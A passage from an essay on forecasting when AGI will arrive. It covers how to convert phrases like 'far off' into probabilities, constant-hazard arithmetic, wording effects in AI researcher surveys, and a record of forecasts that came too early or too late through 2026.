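The debt figure is sensitive to much milder changes. If growth were one percentage point faster every year, the same debt in dollars would be about 130% of output in 2056 instead of 175%. This is a rough calculation, since faster growth would also change interest rates and tax revenue. AI could also make the debt worse, for instance by putting so many people out of work that payroll tax revenue collapsed.

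CBO does not claim that such outcomes are impossible. It publishes estimates of how uncertain its projections are, and Congress needs a central figure to work with. But readers cannot tell from the central figure of 1.8% alone how likely CBO thinks an AI boom is. If there were a 10% chance that growth in some future year would be 30%, and a 90% chance that it would be 1.8%, the average would be 4.6% but the median would still be 1.8%.

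If Congress prepares only for 1.8%, its *implied forecast*, the probabilities it would have to believe for its plans to make sense, gives an AI boom almost no chance. Members of Congress may never have considered the question. CBO's other big assumption, as the reporters Lawder and Cowan explain, is that the tax and spending laws and tariff policies of early December will stay in place for a decade. That assumption is much easier to notice, since everyone involved knows that it is a convention and that Congress will change the laws. A reader who sees "175%" is much less likely to ask what CBO assumed about AI.

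### When "no change" is a good forecast

A forecast of no change is often hard to beat. In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff found that it predicted exchange rates over the following year as well as the leading economic models did. Karnofsky's everyday examples include would-be presidents who promise to unite the parties and people who announce that college will be obsolete in ten years. Anyone who bets against all such claims will win most of the time.

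That record comes mainly from short periods, and it weakens as the period gets longer, because small yearly chances add up. A forecaster who says every January that nothing fundamental will change that year, and is right 98% of the time, deserves her reputation, but her record doesn't prove that AGI won't arrive before 2060.

"No change" is also ambiguous when something is already changing fast, because it can mean that the level will stay the same or that the trend will continue. By 1965 the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. Someone who expected the number to stay the same would have predicted about 60 components for 1975. Moore expected the doubling to continue and predicted 65,000.

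Karnofsky takes seriously the objection that the world doesn't change as fast as AI forecasters suggest, but this objection has the same ambiguity. Even growth of 2% a year, which sounds uneventful, makes an economy more than fifty times larger over 200 years. Someone who extends the trend of the last two centuries predicts more steady growth, while someone who extends the longer history of acceleration predicts an explosion. Karnofsky suggests that the steady growth of the last 200 years could be a "blip", but it could equally be a sign that the older pattern has ended.

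If AI stayed at a constant level, the systems of 2040 could do only what today's can. Hardly anyone who calls AGI distant believes this. Ng described one year's advances as one year of a 50- or 100-year journey, which assumes steady progress. He gets a late date because he thinks the journey is long. That is a forecast, and others can ask how he measured the distance. A person who says only that things will go on as now has not said whether she means the level or the trend, and she may be picturing today's AI in the world of 2040.

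People who expect AGI soon can misuse persistence too. Some extend a steep curve of AI progress until it reaches human level in a few years, and present the result as simple extrapolation. They still have to explain why they chose that curve, why it won't flatten, and why the point it reaches would be AGI. Trends do end, and Karnofsky calculates that even today's rate of economic growth can't last more than about another 8,000 years.

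### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a way to detect an unjustified preference for the status quo. Someone who objects to increasing something is asked whether reducing it would also be bad. If she objects to both, she is claiming that the present amount is about right, and she should be able to explain why. The paper's main example is human intelligence. Many people dislike the idea of making everyone cleverer by medical means, but would not want everyone to be slightly less clever either.

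The test applies most directly to plans. Suppose a government has fifty officials preparing for advanced AI and rejects a proposal to hire fifty more as premature. It can then ask whether it would be happy to dismiss twenty-five. If not, it needs a reason to think fifty is the right number, other than already having fifty. It may have a good one, since specialists are expensive to recruit, and Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of making a change can justify leaving things alone.

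The test is weaker for forecasts, because the present is evidence about the future. Someone who doubts both that AI progress will speed up and that it will slow down can fairly say that this year's pace is the best guide to next year's, whereas the present level of human intelligence gives no similar reason to think that it is the best level. But if she expects progress to continue at today's pace, she can't consistently plan for a world in which AI stays as it is.

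A variation is to swap the starting point. If CBO had always added a full percentage point to growth for AI, and an analyst now proposed cutting this to 0.1, her colleagues would ask for evidence. If today's evidence would not persuade them to make the cut, CBO is keeping its current low figure partly because it started there. An engineer at a company where everyone expects AGI within three years can do the same exercise in reverse, by asking whether the evidence would have convinced her of that date if all her colleagues had expected it to take fifty.

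## Working out the forecast behind the words "far off"

In 2015 Ng put the danger from AI centuries away and LeCun put it a few decades away, and both said nobody needed to worry yet. "Far off" covers both forecasts and many others. Most people who use the phrase never give a number, but they usually can if asked the right questions. A little arithmetic then gives the rest of their forecast.

### What people hear in "remote" and "unlikely"

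American intelligence analysts had trouble with such words in 1951, when they wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts, what this meant. Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65%, which startled the official, who had thought the phrase meant a much lower chance. Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had all approved the wording, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

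Several organisations have since tried to standardise what such words mean. US intelligence agencies use "remote" for chances of 1 to 5% and "unlikely" for 20 to 45%, so Fermi's 10% in 1939 was too high to count as remote. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "unlikely" for anything up to 33%. In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported that people in 24 countries generally took the IPCC's phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the scientists intended, though printing the numbers beside the words helped.

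"Far off" leaves open both how many years the speaker has in mind and how sure she is. Alexander suspected that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" appealed to people because it was vague in this way. He complained in Astral Codex Ten that the phrase sounds enough like "not zero" to protect a speaker from being called arrogant and enough like "don't worry" to reassure everyone. A speaker who uses it never has to check whether any single number would do both.

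### From a phrase to a number

Suppose the head of a university wants to take out a 20-year loan to build a school of translation. A colleague asks whether AGI might leave the school without students, and she replies that AGI is far off. The colleague can work out her forecast in five steps.

He first settles which event they are talking about, and they agree on AGI itself, not just a better translation program. Professional forecasters sometimes get this step wrong. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a panel of AI experts, records a correction to one of the panel's results. The institute had reported 23% as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would say that a "rapid" scenario fitted best. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues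 to call it rapid.

Next he needs a date, and he gets 2046 from the loan. Without a date, she could agree that AGI is possible but have the year 3000 in mind.

When he asks for a probability, she says she has no idea. So he asks her to choose between two ways of winning an imaginary prize, payable in 2046. She can bet that AGI will have arrived by then, or that she will draw the one red ball from a bag of twenty. She bets on AGI, so she must think it more than 5% likely. When four of the twenty balls are red, she prefers the bag, so her probability is below 20%. After a few more tries, she settles on 10%.

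He then checks this estimate against other dates. She has also said that AGI won't come in her grandchildren's lifetimes, but a 10% chance every 20 years comes to about a third over 80 years. She has to revise one of these statements or explain why AGI is less likely to arrive in the later decades.

Finally he looks at her plans. She has turned down the bank's offer to let the university out of the loan if demand for translators collapsed. The offer would cost an extra £1 million and save £20 million in a collapse. If AGI were sure to cause one, the offer would be worth taking at any probability of AGI above 5%. Perhaps her real figure is lower than 10%, or perhaps she thinks people will still want to study translation. He can't tell which from her plans alone, so he has to ask.

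### What a constant chance implies

Checking the forecast against other dates requires a rule for converting the probability that AGI arrives by one date into the probability that it arrives by another. The simplest rule is a constant hazard rate, which means that each year, if AGI has not yet arrived, it has the same chance of arriving. No distribution is neutral, but this one suits a person who claims to know nothing about timing, since she has no grounds for thinking that chance is higher in one decade than in the next.

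If AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving each year, the chance of *n* years passing without it is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For a 10% chance within 20 years, (1 − *h*)²⁰ = 0.9, so *h* is about 0.53%, or 1 in 190. The median arrival time is the *n* at which (1 − *h*)ⁿ = 0.5, which is 20 × log 0.5 / log 0.9, or about 130 years.

| Chance within 20 years | Yearly chance | Chance within 50 years | Chance within 100 years | Median wait |
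|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 90 | 43% | 67% | about 60 years |
| 10% | 1 in 190 | 23% | 41% | about 130 years |
| 5% | 1 in 390 | 12% | 23% | about 270 years |
| 1% | 1 in 1,990 | 2.5% | 4.9% | about 1,380 years |

Someone who gives AGI "maybe one chance in a hundred" by 2046 may be picturing a date around 2100. But if the chance is the same every year, her forecast implies a median arrival date of about 3400, which is as far ahead of us as the seventh century is behind. If her median is actually around 2100, she should give AGI about a 17% chance by 2046. Davidson used base rates to reach a similar conclusion about forecasts below 5%.

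AI researchers' pooled forecasts fit a constant yearly chance surprisingly well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122. If the yearly chance were constant, 10% within 20 years would imply 50% within 132. On the same question in the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. A constant chance that reached 10% by 2037 would have reached 50% in 2115. These figures average the answers of hundreds of people, few of whom may believe the chance is constant.

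### A low chance now and a high one later

The waits in the table don't apply if the head of the university thinks the yearly chance of AGI is low now and will rise. Suppose she gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2046 but puts her median at 2086. Her yearly chance is then about 0.26% for the first twenty years and 1.6% for the next forty, six times as high. The rise could also be gradual. If the yearly chance doubles every twenty years, a 5% chance by 2046 implies a median wait of 77 years instead of 270, and a 1% chance implies 123 years instead of 1,380.

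She may be right. AGI may need hardware that engineers will take two decades to develop, or several unrelated problems may stand in the way. But then she is claiming to know what is missing and roughly how long it will take to supply. She can claim this without contradicting herself if she meant only that nobody can name the year, and others can then ask how she knows. If she meant that nobody can know anything about the timing, she can't say that AGI is very unlikely in the next twenty years but not in the forty after that.

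The yearly chance of AI arriving could also be higher now than it will be later, for example because spending on AI can't keep growing at its present rate. Davidson used a generalised form of Laplace's rule, in which the yearly chance falls with each year that AI doesn't arrive. Under that rule, a 10% chance within 20 years implies a median arrival time of 180 years from now.

People who expect AGI soon often have to assume that its yearly chance of arriving will fall for their forecasts to be consistent. If that chance stays constant, a 50% chance within five years implies a 94% chance within twenty. Anyone who accepts the first figure but rejects the second needs to explain why AGI would become less likely each year if it doesn't arrive in the next five. The limits on spending might be the reason, but that is also a claim about how the yearly chance will change over time.

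### Decoding Ng and the AI100 panel

Ng's remark that general intelligence might take hundreds or thousands of years could mean at least two things. He may have been giving a central estimate. If the chance of arrival is the same each year, a median of 300 years implies about a 9% chance within the 40 years the Fusion reporter asked about, and a median of 1,000 years implies just under 3%. Or he may have meant that AGI would almost certainly take more than a century. If he was 95% sure of that, the same assumption gives a median of about 1,350 years and a 2% chance within the 40 years. His remark is consistent with both a 9% chance and a 2% chance, which might call for quite different plans.

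By 2023 Ng's figure was 30 or 50 years. Moving from a median of 300 years to one of 40 requires raising the yearly chance of AGI more than sevenfold, and eight more years without AGI would, if anything, have lowered that chance. Either Ng had learned a good deal about AI, which would be a sensible reason to change his mind, or he never meant his earlier figure as an estimate.

A sentence from the first AI100 report is harder to interpret. AI100 is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In its *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), the 17 panel members dismissed the frightening AI of films and novels as fiction and wrote that "no race of superhuman robots" was on the horizon "or probably even possible".

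The event here, a race of robots, is much more demanding than AGI, which could be just software that does every office job. The report looked ahead fifteen years, to life in a typical North American city in 2030, so "on the horizon" presumably means by about then. The panel in effect gave the event a probability close to zero for that period.

The forecast that such robots are "probably" not possible puts more than half of the probability on "never", so it has no median date. Suppose a reader gives 60% to "never" and thinks that, if they are possible, the median wait is 60 years. She agrees with the panel that the robots are probably impossible, but she still gives them about an 18% chance of existing within 50 years.

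In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Stuart Russell read the sentence as a claim that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible. He wrote that he had never before known serious AI researchers to say so in public, and compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He complained that the panel offered no arguments or evidence, and asked what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

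Russell may have read too much into the panel's sentence. The panel could have meant only to dismiss Hollywood robots. If so, the sentence contained no forecast about AGI, and nobody should have taken it as reassurance about AGI.

The same overview stated that "general purpose" AI did not yet exist and that each application took years of focused research. This only described AI in 2016, but a reader could easily have taken it as a forecast. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the project's third panel, as saying that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools have gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality". The superhuman robots have not appeared, and the 2016 panel may well be right about 2030.

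### Asking about the next two years

Asking for a short-term forecast is a good way to check a long-term one because people know more about the near future. Yudkowsky did this with the conference panel that had agreed AGI was very far off. He asked its members for the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years, and got two hesitant answers. He reasoned that anyone who understands AI well enough to say what it won't do in ten years should readily be able to name much less impressive feats it won't manage in two.

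Yudkowsky thought the panelists had been saying what respectable scientists say to calm the hype, and that his question made them try for the first time to picture the next two years of research. They may also have been wary because Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was in the audience. Yudkowsky joked that if they named anything too easy, Hassabis would have DeepMind do it.

The panel's forecast about Winograd schemas, the pronoun test, seems to have held, but only barely, because a program scored above 90% in 2019. Someone who had made the same forecast for ten years with equal confidence would have been badly wrong.

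### Two wordings, seventy years apart

Grace's 2016 survey asked one randomly chosen group when machines could do every *task* and the other group when they could do every *occupation*. The estimate was 44 years for tasks and 121 or 122, depending on the account, for occupations. (Each figure is the point at which the average of everyone's distributions reaches 50%.) An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

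*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* compares results from three rounds of the surveys that AI Impacts runs. A former AI Impacts employee wrote the essay.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, but one of the explanations they suggest is the order of the questions. Before estimating a date for "all occupations", the occupations group had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having put that job decades away, they may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later still. The tasks group had first considered individual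 tasks, nearly all of which researchers expected AI to do within ten years.

People may also understand "task" narrowly, as something well specified or purely mental, whereas a job includes physical work and vague responsibilities. The former employee thinks this is the best guess. But if physical work explains the whole gap, researchers must be expecting robot hands to take more than fifty years to catch up, even with help from AI that can do any mental task.

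Some participants may instead have answered when machines *will* take over all jobs. The survey's instructions to both groups specified feasibility, not adoption, but the mistake is easy to make. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment.

The tasks question also asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question did not. This probably explains little of the difference between the two forecasts, because most participants would have had to notice the missing phrase and expect a catastrophe big enough to delay AI by decades.

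Yudkowsky's harsher explanation was that people had no real estimate and gave the answer that seemed socially proper. Some of his readers thought the order of the questions was a more likely cause, and it does explain the direction of the gap more simply. Nobody has settled which explanation is right, though asking the same people both questions would be an obvious start.

Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks for a probability or a date. Half of the participants gave the probability of an event within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half gave the number of years until the event was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In 2023, the first method gave a median of 34 years until machines can do every task, and the second gave 17. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, so they weight them equally. The colleague at the university fixed a date and asked for a probability,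 which tends to produce later forecasts, so he should also have fixed a probability and asked for a date.

The gap between tasks and occupations persists in the newest results. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but the 2026 review still treats the 2023 survey as the latest large one. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combines that survey's two questions into a single date, 2073, and notes that such analysis takes a number of judgement calls.

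The late dates deserve particular caution. Participants who gave probabilities for fixed years gave none for dates more than 50 years away, so 2116 is partly an extrapolation. The fitted curves also assume that everyone thinks the event will happen eventually, whereas the former employee rounds 2116 to "maybe never".

### Are the numbers just made up?

People probably invent such numbers on the spot to a large extent. A researcher with a settled view of the date would not halve her estimate because somebody phrased the question differently.

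Small probabilities can move even more. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys, Katja Grace discusses an experiment in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of human extinction nearly a million times lower than other people did. Grace doubts that this undermines her own results, since researchers have seen the effect only once, and a person who means one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. But she accepts that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and vary so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate.

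Her defence is that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already guessing about the future, and she would rather it used the guesses of many well-informed people than the unacknowledged guess of whoever is in charge.

The sceptic's objection also applies to the words "far off". A researcher who invents "2116" when asked for a year was presumably no better informed when she said "far off". The number only makes a mistake easier to spot. If a change of wording can move her estimate by seventy years, her feeling that AGI is distant is no more reliable than the estimate.

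The invented numbers also give little support to planning as if AGI were certain to be far away. Even on the occupations question, which produced the latest dates, researchers in 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2037. Although the university head's own 10% is poor evidence about when AGI will arrive, it gives her good reason to reconsider the loan.

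## Reasons for expecting a distant date, and how they have fared

Many people who expect AGI to arrive late base this on claims about AI and the economy, not on ignorance of the date. They argue that AI researchers have promised too much since the 1950s, that today's systems lack an essential ingredient, or that new technology takes decades to change an economy. Others can check these claims, and events since 2025 have tested them severely.

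### Sixty years of being twenty years away

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that over a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years away. A sceptic can fairly complain that people have been predicting AGI in about twenty years since the 1960s.

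The early record of AI prediction is better than its reputation. In a 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that AI hype did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how wild the famous predictions were. For example, the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop hoped that a summer's work would bring a significant advance on one or more problems, and later writers turned this into a plan to solve AI in a summer. When Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, nearly all of them expected human-level machines to take at least twenty years, and many said fifty or more. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, so many of the best-known broken promises come from one generation of researchers.

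Failed predictions that AI would arrive soon are also weaker evidence for a late date than they seem. If a weather forecaster turns out to be useless, his forecast of rain is not evidence of sun. Likewise, someone who stops believing AI forecasters should return to whatever she would have thought without them.

If the errors in predictions of AI's arrival all run in one direction, a forecaster can correct for them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that, as of April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. If she multiplies their wait by three, the date moves from 2030 to 2040. To reach 2100, she has to multiply it by fifteen, and she would need a reason to choose so large a number.

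### Something essential is missing

Ng said in 2015 that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and in 2026 he still put it many decades away. Other sceptics argue more specifically that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast quantities of text, while a person can often learn something from a single example and keep learning on the job. If this difference is fundamental, making the models bigger will not remove it.

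In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about method, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect somebody to find the missing idea next year. Even so, people often cite the figure as evidence for a late date.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind seems to hold roughly that combination of views. He has said that AGI still needs three breakthroughs: continual learning, an internal model of how the world works, and better reasoning and planning. Yet he was one of the three company heads who predicted AGI within five years, so he must think that researchers are already close to all of these breakthroughs.

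A list of missing parts can justify confidence that AGI is not near. In one of Davidson's calculations, going from one missing part to three cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 0.8%, but he assumed that the parts were unrelated and that nobody knew how far along any of them was. To use a figure like 0.8%, a sceptic has to show that the parts are unrelated and that work on them is going slowly.

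"Current approaches" also keep changing. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four sources of recent progress: training on more data, training by trial and error, letting models think for longer before they answer, and equipping them to carry out tasks on their own as agents. Only the first is scaling as most people meant it in 2020. The 76% may have been right that scaling alone will not suffice, but developers were never going to rely only on that.

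### Less than one chance in a thousand

The participant who cited Deutsch on the unpredictability of new science had started that online discussion with a post in October 2025. The writer put the chance of AGI arriving within seven years at well under 0.1%, and thought it less likely than Jill Stein of the Green Party had been to win the US presidency in 2024. The post's definition of AGI is demanding and requires a system to learn from as few examples as a human does, make as few mistakes, and handle new situations as well.

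Most of the post gives evidence. The writer argues that test scores overstate what language models can do, because companies favour tests that the models can partly pass and that software can mark. The models had done badly in real work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, had found that programmers were 19% less productive with an AI assistant. Agents mostly failed, and there was little data to train better ones.

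These are respectable reasons for doubting that language models will become AGI. But the writer expects AGI to come from another approach, and says there is "no telling how long" it will take to discover. In the next sentence, the writer calls it extremely unlikely that this approach, even if discovered soon, would get from conception to working AGI within seven years. The writer gives no evidence connecting the two statements, which makes this one of the clearest written examples of the distance inference.

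The 0.1% is hard to defend for this route to AGI. The writer has to multiply the chance that the right idea already exists, or soon will, by the chance that researchers then develop it in time. The result is just under the limit, at 0.09%, if each chance is 3%, but ten times too high, at 1%, if each is 10%. In the discussion, the writer called the chance that the idea already exists "basically unknowable". If it could be anything up to 100%, the chance of developing the idea in time would have to be below 0.1%, and the writer declined to estimate that chance.

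A critic replied with the example of large language models. In 2018 the technique was known from only a paper or two, and the best AI could not pass a science test for 14-year-olds. Within seven years, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the technique, researchers had posted 40,000 papers about it, and it had solved new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A reader in 2018 would surely have called a forecast of all this extremely unlikely.

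The critic does not expect language models to become AGI, and told the story only to show how far an idea can get in seven years. The story made a starting estimate near 50% seem reasonable to the critic, who would not have objected to one below 20%.

The writer reasonably replied that language models were still not AGI after those seven years. The story shows rapid progress but not the arrival of AGI. The writer also gave slower examples. The standard method of training neural networks took 41 years to go from invention to its breakthrough in image recognition, and LeCun's own estimate for the research plan he published in 2022 implies 12 years or more. But the writer admitted to having no idea which example was most apt. Someone in that position has grounds for doubting that AGI will arrive by 2032, but not for betting a thousand to one against it. The critic also pointed out that the right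 idea might already be ten years old, in papers that hardly anyone reads.

The forecast runs until 2032, but it has already lost some of its support. The post challenged readers to get a new scientific insight out of a language model. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

Agents have improved too. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

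METR's findings have also changed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The earlier post had said that marked improvement in these weak areas would be a reason to think AGI is closer, and by that standard 0.1% is now too low.

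### New technology spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because hospitals, courts and factories adopt new tools slowly, whatever the tools can do in a laboratory. This is a reason to expect transformative AI late, but it leaves the date of AGI open. A company could build AGI in 2030 and hospitals might still not use it widely in 2045.

Slow adoption would delay AGI itself only if developers need the outside world to build it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, raises the possibility that nobody can develop AGI in the lab alone. If AI has to learn a nurse's or a site manager's job by doing it, slow adoption also slows its learning.

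Ege Erdil similarly thinks that completely replacing remote workers will take far more computing power and far more data from real work, and that better software cannot make up for a shortage of either. His median date for full replacement was 2045 when Ord collected it. Erdil's distribution has moved earlier since 2023, according to Ord's essay for Forethought.

This argument has held up better than the others. AI has spread faster than forecasters expected, but it has not yet transformed anything as large as a national economy. Most participants in a forecasting panel that Todd joined expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. But Todd and most other forecasters also correctly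 expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, by the economist Tadepalli (2026), uses a version of the argument against the most dramatic readings of METR's estimate. AI that can do AI research may still lack the data to learn other kinds of work, and METR's evidence covers only AI research. Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused so much of Anthropic's acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest models instead of an older one. That implies a speedup of about 1.3 times.

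Tadepalli is arguing only that superintelligence is unlikely by the end of 2027. Ten years ago nobody would have bothered to write that down.

### Forecasts that came too late

Wilbur Wright recalled in a 1908 speech that in 1901, after a disappointing season of glider trials, he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The supplement *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives his prediction as a thousand years. On 9 October 1903, ten weeks before the brothers flew, the *New York Times* estimated from how long birds need to evolve wings that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years.

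Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech in September 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and thought of the nuclear chain reaction that same month.

Forecasts of AI's arrival have also moved earlier. In 2021 Metaculus users expected the first truly general AI in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033.

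The largest errors have been in mathematics. The superforecasters, for example, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. According to Todd, over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

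Todd had thought he was more optimistic than most, and had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon make this kind of progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

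### Forecasts that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought AI would read scans better than radiologists could within five years, or possibly ten, but hospitals are still hiring them.

Driverless cars have a longer list of missed dates. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. General Motors gave up on Cruise, its robotaxi company, after spending billions of dollars on it. Another company, Waymo, carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, so driverless cars were possible but arrived later than promised.

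The shortest AGI forecasts have started to fail too. In April 2024 Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but it was not. Todd thinks company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who heard "six months" and assumed six to eighteen months would have done well.

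*AI 2027* has been checked the most carefully. This detailed scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's numbers with what had happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. Someone who used the scenario as a timetable would have been only a little too early.

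### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Press reports of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast contradict one another, so his own record is the safest source. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median dates for AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When he held it | Kokotajlo's median for AGI |
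|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 |
| February to April 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |

When *AI 2027* appeared, 2027 was its authors' mode, or most likely year, and their medians were later. In early 2026 several newspapers compared that old mode with a new median and reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast by far more than he had.

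His dates have since moved back towards the present. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) made their dates slightly earlier again.

METR's estimate in November caused a much bigger change. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues now all think that an AI better at AI research than the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AGI in Kokotajlo's sense before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Since that range spans 50%, the December 2030 median is out of date, and the group's medians must now be fairly close to the end of 2027.

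Nobody looking at the table in 2023 could have told whether the next change would be to an earlier or a later date. A forecaster who knows that she will move her date earlier next year already has a reason to move it now. For the same reason, the change in Metaculus's forecast from 2049 to 2033 does not show that the date will keep getting earlier.

Others have changed their minds less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives the superhuman AI researcher somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year, when it is only a possibility. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Ng, by contrast, still says many decades.

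Even the sceptics' dates have moved much closer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant that advanced AI might arrive in 10 or 20 years, while people with "long timelines" saw no sign of it in the next 30. A 2016 essay took 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By 2025, many of the people known for their long timelines were themselves saying 10 or 20 years, like the "alarmists" they used to criticise.

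A reader of Toner's essay objected that this had happened mainly among people in technology. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs. They laughed, and one answered, "not in our lifetimes".

Some people think AGI has already arrived. Cowen said that o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, was AGI. The forum post replied that if o3 was AGI, AGI matters less than everyone had said. If AGI must be able to do virtually any cognitive task, it had not arrived by the end of 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent's work still fell short of a professional's on nearly six projects in ten.

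### What the hits and misses prove

People remember Rutherford and the *New York Times* because they were so badly wrong, and tend to forget sceptics who were right. For example, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within twenty years, and anyone who doubted him was correct.

Even good forecasters will sometimes give a low probability to an event that happens. Suppose a panel gives 50 unrelated events a 2.3% chance each, and every estimate is correct. The chance that at least one of the events happens is 1 − 0.977⁵⁰, or about 69%. People then remember that event as an example of expert blindness and forget the other 49. The Olympiad result does count against the superforecasters, because someone who gave it a 20% chance thought it almost nine times as likely as they did, but it is only one result.

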